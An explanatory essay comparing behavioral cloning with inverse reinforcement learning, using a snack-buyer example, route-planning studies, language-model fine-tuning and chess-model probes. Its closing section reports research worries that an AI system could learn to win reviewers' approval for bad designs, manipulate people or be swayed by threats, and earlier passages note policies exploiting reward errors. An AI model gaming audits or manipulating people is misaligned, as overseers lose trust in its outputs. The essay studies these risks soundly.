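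On Shah and colleagues' mazes, this method scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator, which suggests that the earlier difficulty came mostly from learning a planner and then running it in reverse. The method also worked with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, even though the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true rewards. All the methods that imitated the demonstrations scored 0 or less.

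The method can even correct systematic errors, as in another test where the arm only had to reach a goal and the demonstrator circled the wrong point. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labeled states per task, the system scored 0.93. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states per task, the score fell to 0.50, and on the pick-and-place task it fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the available behavior allows.

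The proof holds only if the mix of behavior is the same in training and in use. If new demonstrators missed the goal in the opposite direction, the system would correct their errors the wrong way. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that when the labeled states didn't cover all the states the policy might reach, the network sometimes predicted high rewards for the wrong states, and the policy exploited these errors.

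For the snack buyer, an engineer would need records from many other workers whose real preferences were known. If most workers with the same purchase pattern really preferred salad, the system would infer that this one does too. But the researchers knew the true rewards in their simulations because they had set them. For real workers, somebody would have to label their preferences, and whoever decided that an evening doughnut was a lapse would be supplying the normative assumption.

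### Ranking the demonstrations

It is often easier to say which of two attempts went better than to put a number on either. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It looks for a reward function that explains a ranking of the demonstrations, instead of one that makes the demonstrations look good. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the model says that

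P(j ranks above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)),

and training adjusts the reward function to make the actual ranking as probable as possible. A reward of zero for everything, which fits any behavior in ordinary IRL, would make every ranking a coin toss, so a single ranked pair is enough to count against it.

Because the ranking shows a direction of improvement, the system can do better than any demonstration. If three robots move forward one, two and three meters, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best, a reward for forward movement explains the ranking. A system that maximizes that reward may go ten meters. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated walking robots and Atari games, and it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The walking demonstrations came from partly trained policies, and some tests used only the worst nine. Each reward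 network trained on 5,000 random pairs of short clips. The method still worked when the rankings contained considerable noise.

In the walking tests, the rankings came from the true reward, so they reflected the right goal, but a human's rankings may not. The formula is a Boltzmann model of how people judge, and it has the same limits as a Boltzmann model of how people act. If the snack buyer ranked past snacks, doughnuts might come first in the evening and last in the morning, and T-REX would learn from whichever ranking it was given.

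Later researchers removed the need for a human ranker by adding noise to synthetic demonstrations and ranking the noisier ones lower, as Schwarzer and colleagues describe. This assumes that noise makes behavior worse, which is reasonable for a skilled demonstrator. But if a demonstrator always made the same wrong choice, adding noise would sometimes correct it, and the automatic ranking would count the correction as a failure.

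### Comparing several demonstrators

When there are several demonstrators, the differences between them may help to reveal their mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method called IRLEED that estimates how skilled each person is while it infers the reward. It assumes that demonstrator i follows a soft planner with their own randomness βᵢ, and pursues the reward

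Rᵢ = R + εᵢ,

where R is the true reward, the same for everyone, and εᵢ is that person's deviation from it. The system fits all of these at once and keeps only R.

In small grid worlds, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. In a spacecraft-landing game with erratic and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 28% higher than the best demonstrator when it could practice in the game, while the standard method it built on scored 32% lower. On two Atari games, using a mix of recordings from people and a trained program, it beat the standard method by 17%.

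Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that their method may not find the true reward, because other combinations of R and εᵢ fit the data equally well. It could even set R to zero and attribute everything to personal deviations. To prevent this, they penalize large deviations, so R captures whatever the demonstrators have in common. This is a sensible way to remove individual quirks, but it treats a shared mistake as a goal. If every worker in the office gave in to doughnuts in the evening, IRLEED would include eating them in the shared reward.

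Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the engineer to state an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The system then discards every reward function under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions, and the set can end up close to the true reward function even if none of the demonstrators is near-optimal.

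Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one of them and ignored the other 19. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For maximum-entropy IRL it hardly changed (0.564 to 0.550), because that method favors what most people do, and most of these demonstrators walked past any given shortcut.

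In a second test, five demonstrators wrote out arithmetic steps for a language model to learn from, and each knew how to use only one of five tools. The reward inferred by the researchers' method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for maximum-entropy IRL. A reward that treated all answers alike would have scored 50%.

The limits have to be right, because the inferred preference can depend on them. Suppose one snack is worth 1 to the worker and the other is worth 0. If salad is the better one, the worker lost an average of 0.45 per choice by taking 90 doughnuts. If the doughnut is better, the worker lost an average of 0.55 by taking 110 salads. A limit of 0.6 allows both preferences, but a limit of 0.5 leaves only the preference for salad. A limit of 0.4 rules out both, so the engineer can at least tell that something is wrong. When the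 true limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test, but this requires a test that already measures what the person wants.

The limits also always allow a reward that is the same for everything, since nobody loses anything under it. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

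### Correcting the data for a clone

The simplest way to clean the data for cloning is to filter out the bad demonstrations, but to do that, the engineer has to choose between the temptation account and the ordering-error account before training starts. With the snacks, removing the 90 doughnuts produces a clone that always buys salad, and removing the 110 salads produces one that always buys doughnuts.

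Weighting the data is less drastic but requires the same choice. Suppose each evening doughnut counts only w times as much as any other purchase in the log loss. The clone's probability of buying a doughnut in the evening becomes

80w / (80w + 20).

With w = 1/36, this is 10%, the same as in the morning. The logarithm of 36 is 3.58, the temptation that the first account removes from the evening doughnut. If an engineer instead gives the morning salads a weight of 1/36, the clone orders a doughnut 80% of the time in the morning, as the ordering-error account would predict without its bias. So the weight is a model of the worker's mistakes, even though it looks like a setting for the training data.

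A third option is to keep all the data and condition on quality. The engineer labels each demonstration as good or bad, gives the label to the clone as an extra input, and sets it to "good" when the clone is in use. This preserves information that filtering would discard, such as how the robot moves in a run that ends badly. But the labels reflect the engineer's judgment, so if the engineer labels every salad purchase "good", a clone that follows the label will buy salads.

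Automatic methods need a substitute for these labels. Beliaev and Pedarsani list earlier methods that require a confidence score for each demonstration, a subset known to come from experts, or knowledge of how the environment works. Brown and colleagues note that methods that look for anomalies in unlabeled data need most demonstrations to be good. On the snack record, a majority rule would drop the evening salads and the morning doughnuts, which agrees with neither account. ILEED, a cloning method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, treats people as noisy versions of an expert. IRLEED beat it by 41% on the mixed Atari recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani also found that ILEED did worse in the spacecraft game when the demonstrators were biased as well as noisy.

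Filtering works well where people agree on the goal and can check whether someone reached it. A robotics engineer can delete runs where the can missed the bin, and a programmer can delete code that fails its tests. These checks would not catch a can that arrived dented, or code that passed its tests but did something its users didn't want.

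## How to choose between them: results from route planning and language models

Most of the comparisons so far used simulated demonstrators or small artificial worlds. In route planning and language modeling, researchers have inferred rewards from human data on a much larger scale.

### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used IRL to learn how people choose routes. Three years later, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world use of IRL.

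The researchers modeled the world's roads as an MDP with about 200 million states. A state is a point on the network, an action is a road segment leading out of it, and the trip ends at the destination. The reward could depend on a segment's predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. The demonstrations were trips that people made over two weeks while using the app's navigation. The researchers trained on 110 million routes and evaluated on 10 million. The average drive covered 9.7 kilometers and about 100 segments.

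Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL would have to plan across this network repeatedly, so the researchers made the problem smaller. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. Where a point had only one way out, they merged it with the next point, since a driver has no choice there. They also split junctions with many exits into several simpler ones. Merging and splitting made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected accuracy.

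Barnes and colleagues also changed the planner so that it chooses probabilistically for the first few steps, as in maximum-entropy IRL, then assumes the best route for the rest of the trip. With a switch after 10 steps, it trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy planner. They suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing all the options nearby and approximating beyond that. In nine test cities, a method that assumed the best route throughout matched 46.8% of drives exactly, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the mixed planner. Allowing for some randomness in people's choices clearly helped, but the 0.2-point difference between the maximum-entropy and mixed planners is small enough to be chance.

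The mixed planner also avoids a problem that maximum entropy has on roads, where drivers can go around in circles. Suppose two roads lead out of every junction and each segment has a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ routes of n segments, each with a weight of exp(−cn), so their total weight is (2 exp(−c))ⁿ. If c is below ln 2, or about 0.69, this total grows with n, so the sum over routes of all lengths is infinite and training fails. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition after seeing such failures in training.

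The table shows how often the recommended route matched the person's route exactly, segment for segment.

| Method | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| IRL, reward based on road features | – | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| IRL, one adjustment per road segment | – | 49.3% | 54.1% |
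| IRL, both combined | 49.6% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The study's headline result is a relative improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality over the hand-tuned penalties. This equals about 7 percentage points for driving and 11 for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers and covers only the nine cities, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them. Exact matching is a strict measure, since one different turn counts as a failure. The average overlap between recommended routes and actual drives rose much less, from 69% to 72% worldwide.

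Barnes and colleagues compared several kinds of IRL but did not train a clone, so the improvement is not evidence that IRL beats cloning on these roads. They argue against cloning because its policy table would be too large. A driver at a given junction turns differently depending on the destination, so a table of policies for every destination would contain |S|²|A| numbers, while a table of rewards would contain only |S||A|. With 200 million states, the first table is 200 million times as large. A neural network could take the destination as an input instead, but it would have to run at every junction for every request. With IRL, Google can compute the rewards once, store them and find each route with a fast search algorithm.

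The reward transfers well to new destinations on familiar roads, but much of it can't transfer to new roads. Nearly all of its 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, which don't help on a newly opened road. In the nine cities, road features alone produced 3.5 points of the full 7.6-point gain for driving. Rewards trained in one region also did worse in others.

Some of these adjustments compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, describes a road in Nottingham that Google had marked as private because it had a gate. The app sent drivers on a long detour, although the gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through. IRL corrected the route by giving that segment a large positive reward. If someone later corrected the map without retraining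 the reward, the app could favor the road too much.

The trips also came from people who were already receiving directions from Google Maps, and some of them probably took a road because the app recommended it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that such routes may not reflect what the wider population prefers.

### A clone and IRL on the same roads

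In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) did compare the two methods, on a much smaller network of 712 road segments in Shanghai. Their data came from 24,470 taxi trips with passengers. They excluded trips of fewer than 15 segments because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them.

A clone and a form of adversarial IRL each learned from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips. Both methods received the same information, including the shortest distance from each road segment to the destination. During training, IRL also generated routes on the map and compared them with real ones. It predicted drivers' routes better than the clone on every measure, and its results were more stable.

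The researchers then tested both methods on destinations that were missing from the training data. The clone did much worse than IRL with 100 or 1,000 trips, but about as well with 10,000. Each trip had at least 15 segments, so with 10,000 trips the clone had seen an average of more than 200 choices per road segment, compared with at least about 20 with 1,000 trips.

The clone also trained faster. Training on 100 trips took about 2 minutes for the clone and 100 minutes for IRL, not counting the time to prepare the inputs. With 10,000 trips, it took about 3 hours for the clone and 5 hours for IRL.

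The distance to the destination was an important input for both methods. An engineer who calculates it from the map has already done part of the planning for the cloned policy. IRL also needed such information, since in early tests a standard version without information about the destination sometimes drove in circles and never arrived.

Both tests used the same roads the models had trained on. Zhao and Liang also removed a road from the map to see how the predicted routes changed, but they had no data on how real drivers would respond. In their review, Tran and colleagues found little evidence on how well learned rewards transfer to other road networks or predict responses to real changes such as a new toll.

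Still, roads suit IRL unusually well. The map supplies the transitions, so the system can plan without practicing in traffic. Trips have many destinations, and a new destination leaves most of the reward unchanged. Most drivers also choose sensibly. The fastest route exactly matches 39% of drives, so a planner that assumes people prefer good routes is roughly right.

Other travel decisions are harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues describe a parent who takes a child to school, goes to work and may stop for groceries on the way home. If the parent seems to avoid a toll road, the reason may be the price, the school's deadline, traffic or not knowing about the road. The apparent detour may even come from a gap in the GPS data. An unrestricted reward function can fit any of these causes as if it were a preference.

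### Fine-tuning a language model with an inferred reward

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioral cloning in which each action adds a token, one of the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as an MDP with known transitions, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. The reward is the only part of the MDP that is missing, and supervised fine-tuning doesn't use one.

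When a language model adds a token, only one text can result, so the equivalence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved applies here. Maximum-entropy IRL can therefore lead to a different policy from fine-tuning only if something restricts the reward.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty on large rewards. They rewrote an existing IRL method, IQ-Learn, so that the loss for each token in an example answer is

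−log π(a | s) + λ(log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

The first part is the usual log loss. The expression in parentheses is the reward for which a soft planner with β = 1 would choose this token with probability π(a | s). The number λ controls the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The penalty connects each token to the rest of the answer. If γ is 1 and the value at the end of the answer is zero, the penalty is zero when V(s) equals the negative log probability of all the remaining tokens. For example, if the model gives each of the last three tokens a probability of 1/2, the value before them should be 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such condition linking one position to the next. The method computes V from the scores the model already gives to possible next tokens, so it needs no second network or new text.

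Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on T5 and PaLM 2, two Google model families. The models had 250 million to 3 billion parameters, so these results are dated. The tasks were grade-school math, two kinds of summarization, and English-to-German translation.

The method usually improved performance a little and increased the variety of the answers more clearly. In translation, for example, PaLM 2 scored 32.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. With the penalty, it scored between 33.7 and 35.7, depending on λ. It scored 34.6 with the λ that did best on separate validation data.

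On PaLM 2, fine-tuning still gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and variety at lower levels of accuracy. IRL's advantage was larger with small datasets and long answers. On the smallest sets of news summaries, fine-tuning began to overfit and got worse as training continued, while the IRL method did not.

When inverse reinforcement learning used only the example answers, each update took 4% longer than ordinary fine-tuning on the smallest T5 model, 44% longer on the middle one and 31% longer on the largest. When the model also wrote its own answers during training, the process took three to five times as long as fine-tuning. This made the answers more varied but hardly improved performance on the math task.

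Wulfmeier and colleagues think practice helped so little because a model can't take back a token it has written. They illustrated this with a small maze in which 10% of moves went wrong. Practice raised the success rate by more than 11% when the learner could return to its path after a mistake, and by much less when it couldn't.

GAIL, the adversarial method, was harder to use. A language model can end its answer at any time, so if the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model can learn to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often wrote until it reached the maximum length. The researchers had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model to make GAIL work well, and found it very difficult to stabilize on PaLM 2.

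They also checked whether the inferred rewards were higher for better answers, using a version of IRL that trained partly on the model's own writing. The rewards' correlation with the quality score was up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for math. Rewards calculated in the same way from an ordinary fine-tuned model had correlations near zero. The low correlation for math makes sense, because the quality score depends only on the final number. Checking that number with a program would give a better reward than inferring one from example solutions.

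By 2025, developers were using such checks. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of how well reinforcement learning can work for mathematical reasoning. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers often learn a reward from people's comparisons of answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses rankings much as T-REX does. Both the checks and the comparisons add information that example answers lack.

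The 2026 test by Kim and colleagues, in which five demonstrators each knew one tool, also relied on added information. It measured only how well a reward ranked answers, so it doesn't show whether a current language model would write better if its developers replaced fine-tuning with IRL. The gains on T5 and PaLM 2 are weak evidence that it would, because today's models are far more capable and their training has more stages.

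### A procedure for choosing

An engineer should first check whether a program or a person can score the result directly. If so, reinforcement learning on that score is usually better than inferring a reward, though demonstrations can still provide a starting point. AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which play Go and StarCraft, started by learning from human games. In both games, a win is easy to recognize but very hard to achieve by playing at random.

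If no such score exists, five questions help to decide between the two methods.

| Question | Cloning is better if | IRL is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system meet new environments? | It will work where the demonstrators worked | The environment will change but people's goals will not |
| Can the engineer simulate the environment? | No, or only poorly | Yes, cheaply and accurately |
| Are many different actions equally good? | The system should reproduce how often people choose each one | Any good action will do |
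| How much data is there? | Enough to cover the situations the system will meet | Little, but the assumed planner is roughly right |
| Should the system match or surpass the demonstrator? | Match | Surpass, by pursuing the same goal with better planning |

The answers often conflict. It makes sense to consider the simulator first, because an engineer who doesn't know where actions lead can't reliably turn a reward into a new plan. For choosing roads, a map is a good enough simulator. For a robot that handles soft objects, a bad simulator may do more harm than a missing reward. A language model can perfectly simulate its own next token, but not a user's reply.

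If the system will face new environments, the engineer should write down exactly what will change. A reward can handle a new destination easily, but it can handle a new road only if it depends on features that the road shares with old ones. A new city may also have different driving habits. If all the demonstrations come from one environment, IRL may have no advantage over cloning. Villin and colleagues found that it did worse than a clone in that case.

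If many actions are equally good, log loss trains the clone to learn how often people choose each one. This is useful for simulating traffic, where the whole mix of routes matters. It is unnecessary if the system needs only one good answer, and Joshi and colleagues showed that a simple rule for correct answers can then be easier to learn. IRL is also worth trying when varied answers are needed, given the results on T5.

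The amount of data at which cloning becomes the better choice depends on the task. The clone in Shanghai needed 10,000 trips for a few hundred road segments, and it would need more in a larger city. An engineer can train both methods on a tenth of the data, then on all of it, and see whether the clone's performance gets closer to the other method's. If the gap narrows quickly, collecting more demonstrations may be easier than building a planner.

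Whether a model can surpass the demonstrator depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. A clone that always takes its most likely action can remove scattered errors, as the chess models did. IRL can do more if people know what they want but can't plan far enough ahead. For example, a driver may want the quickest route but not know the streets well enough to find it. If people make the same mistake every time, neither method can correct it without further information, such as rankings or examples with known goals.

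Even when IRL seems the better choice, it is worth training a clone as well, because this is usually quick and shows whether the reward and planner justify the extra work. The engineer should test both methods on the kind of change that the finished system will face. If destinations will vary, the engineer should reserve all trips to some destinations for testing, because most trips in a random sample would end at places the clone has already seen.

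### When to use neither

The system may need to pursue a different goal from the demonstrators. Suppose a city wants to recommend routes that reduce emissions. Drivers chose their past routes for their own reasons, so neither copying those routes nor inferring the drivers' reward would serve the city's goal. Tran and colleagues point to offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded trips to find a policy for a stated objective. The city would then need separate evidence that drivers would accept the recommendations.

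Neither method guarantees that a route will follow the rules. A clone may occasionally enter a closed street, and an IRL system may do so if it infers a large enough benefit. Tran and colleagues recommend removing impossible or illegal actions from the list of choices, because a system can still choose an action that carries only a finite penalty.

A widely used route planner can change the traffic it plans for. If an app sends thousands of drivers down a quiet street, the street becomes busy. Neither a reward inferred from individual trips nor a cloned policy includes this effect, so the engineer needs a traffic model that calculates how drivers affect one another.

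If the demonstrator is still available, asking them for help may be better than inferring more from old recordings. They can correct the clone in situations it has reached, as in DAgger, or compare several of its attempts. This is rarely possible with old travel records because the drivers are no longer available.

A clone is enough for the snack buyer if prices stay the same and the aim is to buy what the worker would have bought. If the aim is to buy better snacks than the worker does, the next step is to collect different evidence, such as the worker's rating of each snack the following day.

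## How to judge whether imitation avoids modeling humans

A clone can buy the worker's snacks without anyone deciding which of the past purchases were mistakes. There are three ways to interpret this:

- **Imitation escapes the human-model problem.** A clone never separates what a person wants from the person's errors, so nobody has to assume how the two combine.
- **Imitation hides the problem.** Nobody can predict people well without a model of them, so training builds one inside the network, where it is hard to inspect.
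- **Imitation postpones the problem.** A clone needs no account of human error until someone wants it to behave better than the human did.

More than one of these can be true. For example, a training method that doesn't require a theory of people might still produce a network that contains one.

### What training requires

To test whether cloning avoids the problem, we can check whether the clone would change if we changed our account of the worker. The temptation account and the ordering-error account disagree about which snack the worker prefers but predict the same purchases, so training with log loss produces the same clone under either. IRL produces a different system depending on which account the engineer chooses.

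So cloning avoids the problem during training. But the clone still contains a human model in the broad sense, a model of behavior, since its two probabilities represent how the worker chooses. A model of wants and errors would also represent what the worker wants and what mistakes the worker makes. The snack clone is far too small to contain one, but a large network might, whether or not its engineers intended it.

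### What chess models contain

Chess is a good place to look for such a model, because ratings measure a player's skill and chess programs can identify mistakes. Maia is a set of networks that predict human moves, one for each rating level. Their predictions were sometimes inconsistent across levels. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would blunder, and even better players would find it.

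In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced these networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It predicted 53.3% of human moves, averaged over three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia network. The chess programs Leela and Stockfish, at their strongest settings, play far better than most people but predicted only about 44% and 40% of the moves. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability Maia-2 assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, versus only 1% for the original networks.

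Maia-2 has therefore learned how people's mistakes change with skill, without anyone writing down a theory of those mistakes. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human moves.

When Maia-2 imitates a beginner, it might fail to represent important facts about the board, or it might represent them and play badly anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than a million positions where the network blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, to test for 172 facts about the board, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

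The researchers then retrained the network to choose the best move, changing only the last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a move. They trained a separate last layer for each type of fact. On new positions, the network's accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In another test, they left all the weights unchanged and amplified internal features related to the relevant facts. This raised accuracy to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

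A clone can match a person's mistakes without making them for the same reasons. When Maia-2 reproduces a beginner's blunder, it still has most of the information needed to avoid it, which the beginner may not have.

Some of the improvement may come from chess knowledge that the new layers learned in training, since each layer worked much worse on positions involving other facts. The researchers also chose positions that Maia-2 already gets right at high ratings. But the probes and the amplified features support the same conclusion.

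These results partly support the view that imitation produces a hidden model of humans. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's internal evaluation of a position varied with the player's rating. Such an evaluation is closer to a representation of how players judge positions than a list of threatened pieces is. But the network receives the rating as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the player's skill. It also has no label marking the best move as the one the beginner wanted. Jiao and colleagues could retrain the last layer because a chess program had identified the best moves.

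### What language models infer about people

A language model usually has to infer from the text who is writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a human error is a different task from making one. An actress who knows you well could reproduce your mistakes while playing you, without being as error-prone as you are.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can multiply 89 by 97 and write 8633 first, but a model has to factor 8633 to predict the numbers that follow.

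Yudkowsky shows that training rewards a language model for learning about the causes of a text, including the person who wrote it, but he doesn't show how much a given model has learned. Readers also objected that training a model to predict text doesn't settle what kind of system results. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They used several thousand synthetic conversations with invented users for each trait. When the model was asked about the user, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

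This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had formed a representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with no language model involved, did almost as well.

| Trait | Probe inside the language model | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
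| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The probes may therefore have been detecting vocabulary encoded in the language model rather than a representation of the user. The model may still have contained such a representation, but a better test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

Information inside a network may also have no effect on what the network does. *It's How You Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,034 prompts, each written in two styles associated with different genders. Some also ended with a man's or a woman's name. Probes identified the style more than 97% of the time and the gender of the name at most 72% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models' answers changed with the style but not with the name. A model might respond to a style without inferring anything about gender, so the effect of style doesn't establish that the model represents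 the user as a man or a woman.

The results are weaker on less artificial data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on two small models generally beat simple baselines, such as always guessing the largest group, but only in some of the later layers.

A more direct method is to trace how a network arrives at a statement about the user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes going to the gym and lifting heavy weights. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply as a Wikipedia information box with a gender field, then traced which neurons contributed to the answer "Male". Tracing gives better evidence of an inference than a probe does, because it follows the path from the user's words to the output. But the format forced the model to name a gender, and the model might not make the same inference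 in an ordinary conversation.

Language models can infer things about the people they talk to, but the evidence for this is weaker than the high probe scores suggest. Llama-2-Chat was also trained on human preferences, so we can't conclude from these results what a model trained only by imitation would contain.

### A clone of experimental subjects

Centaur (2025) is a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. One of these experiments is the two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to one of two second choices, which may give a reward. Some people work out which first choice is most likely to lead to the better second one. Others repeat whatever they did before the last reward, which is a worse strategy, and many people mix the two.

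According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduces this whole range of strategies in about the same proportions as people. Its average log loss in predicting people's choices was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. But the paper criticizes claims that Centaur explains human thinking, partly because the model has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice.

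*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. It argues that Centaur could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people, so a good fit is weak evidence about how people think.

This is a fair objection to using Centaur as a psychological theory. For an engineer, it means that a clone can predict people's errors without providing a usable explanation of them. If Centaur predicts that a participant will repeat a bad choice, we can't tell from the prediction alone whether the network represents the person as forgetful, hasty or mistaken about the rules. But the network could still have learned an internal equivalent of a planner, even though it has no explicit one. Probes of Maia-2 found facts about the board that nobody had programmed into it.

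### Grasping a cup and writing a letter

How much a clone has to represent about people depends on the task they demonstrate. When someone grasps a cup, most of the movement depends on the cup's shape and position and on the arm. A robot that learns from recordings of the grasp may pick up a few human traits, such as slow reactions or a habit of pausing before the fingers close. Representing the person's opinions or beliefs would do little to improve its imitation.

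The person's purpose can matter even when the task is only to grasp a cup. Someone may take the cup by its handle to drink, but hold the other side to pass it to a guest. A clone trained on recordings of both would predict the grip better if it could infer from the scene what the person was about to do. An engineer can remove this advantage by recording only one kind of grasp.

The next sentence in a letter of apology depends largely on what the writer did, what the writer thinks the reader knows and how much the writer wants to be forgiven. A network that represents these things will predict letters better than one that represents only grammar, so training on prediction favors networks that model people. An engineer can't remove this incentive by narrowing the task, because human text covers so many subjects.

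In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) expect an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. A robot trained by behavioral cloning falls somewhere in between, because its data come from people but are mostly about objects.

### When someone wants better than human behavior

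An engineer can get better chess from Maia-2 by entering a higher rating, which makes the network imitate stronger players. Nobody has to explain what weaker players do wrong. This works because the training data include stronger players and the ratings identify them. To go beyond the strongest players in the data, the engineer needs another standard, such as the rules for winning or a chess program's evaluations.

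The snack record has no ratings, so an engineer can't make the clone imitate the worker on a better day without deciding which days were better. This limitation and Christiano's argument about mimicry both support the view that imitation postpones the problem of modeling humans.

People can postpone the problem indefinitely if they are content with human performance. A company might want a robot that packs boxes exactly as well as its best employee. A traffic simulation needs clones that drive the way people do, so a clone that drove better would be less accurate.

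Developers of language models supplement imitation with human comparisons of outputs and automatic checks. Comparisons bring back an explicit assumption about how people's judgments relate to what they want. An automatic check avoids that assumption if it tests the right thing, such as whether a proof is correct.

### Whether a human model is dangerous

If a clone contains a human model, this may matter for more than accuracy. Kumar and Garrabrant give several reasons to be cautious about human models in very capable AI systems, and they count imitation as a form of human modeling even when nobody intends it to capture preferences. They don't compare cloning with IRL, but we can ask which of their worries apply to each.

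**Audits.** Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using a powerful AI to design a mass transit system, with people reviewing the design. If the system has learned what people approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good. Suppose half of all proposed designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of the approved designs are good. If the system learns the reviewers' habits so well that they approve everything it proposes, only 50% of the approved designs are good.

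This applies most strongly to an IRL system that infers its reward from people's approval, because it searches for whatever gets the most approval. A clone doesn't run that search, though it may copy the persuasive habits of planners who wrote proposals to get approval. Either system can also pass an audit if the reviewers share the demonstrators' mistakes. Engineers who keep retraining a system until it passes also select for designs that fool reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than a search inside the system, and note that it exists even without human models.

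**Bugs.** A programming error could reverse the sign of a reward. An IRL system that has learned what people care about would then seek what they most dislike. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather see such an error in a system with an abstract goal, such as solving puzzles. An ordinary clone has no reward to reverse, but if engineers have labeled its training data by quality, swapping the labels would make it imitate the worst demonstrations. A related worry is that if a system pursues human values, outsiders could influence it by threatening things people value. This too applies mainly to IRL systems, though a clone might give in to threats if the demonstrator would.

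Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that can model people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. A good psychological model makes it easier to predict what people will overlook and how they will respond to pressure. The risk applies to both methods if the system has learned enough about people. A clone trained on human text has many examples of manipulation to copy, and an IRL system could discover a new form of manipulation if its inferred reward favored the result. Both are of little concern for a robot that has learned only to grasp a cup.

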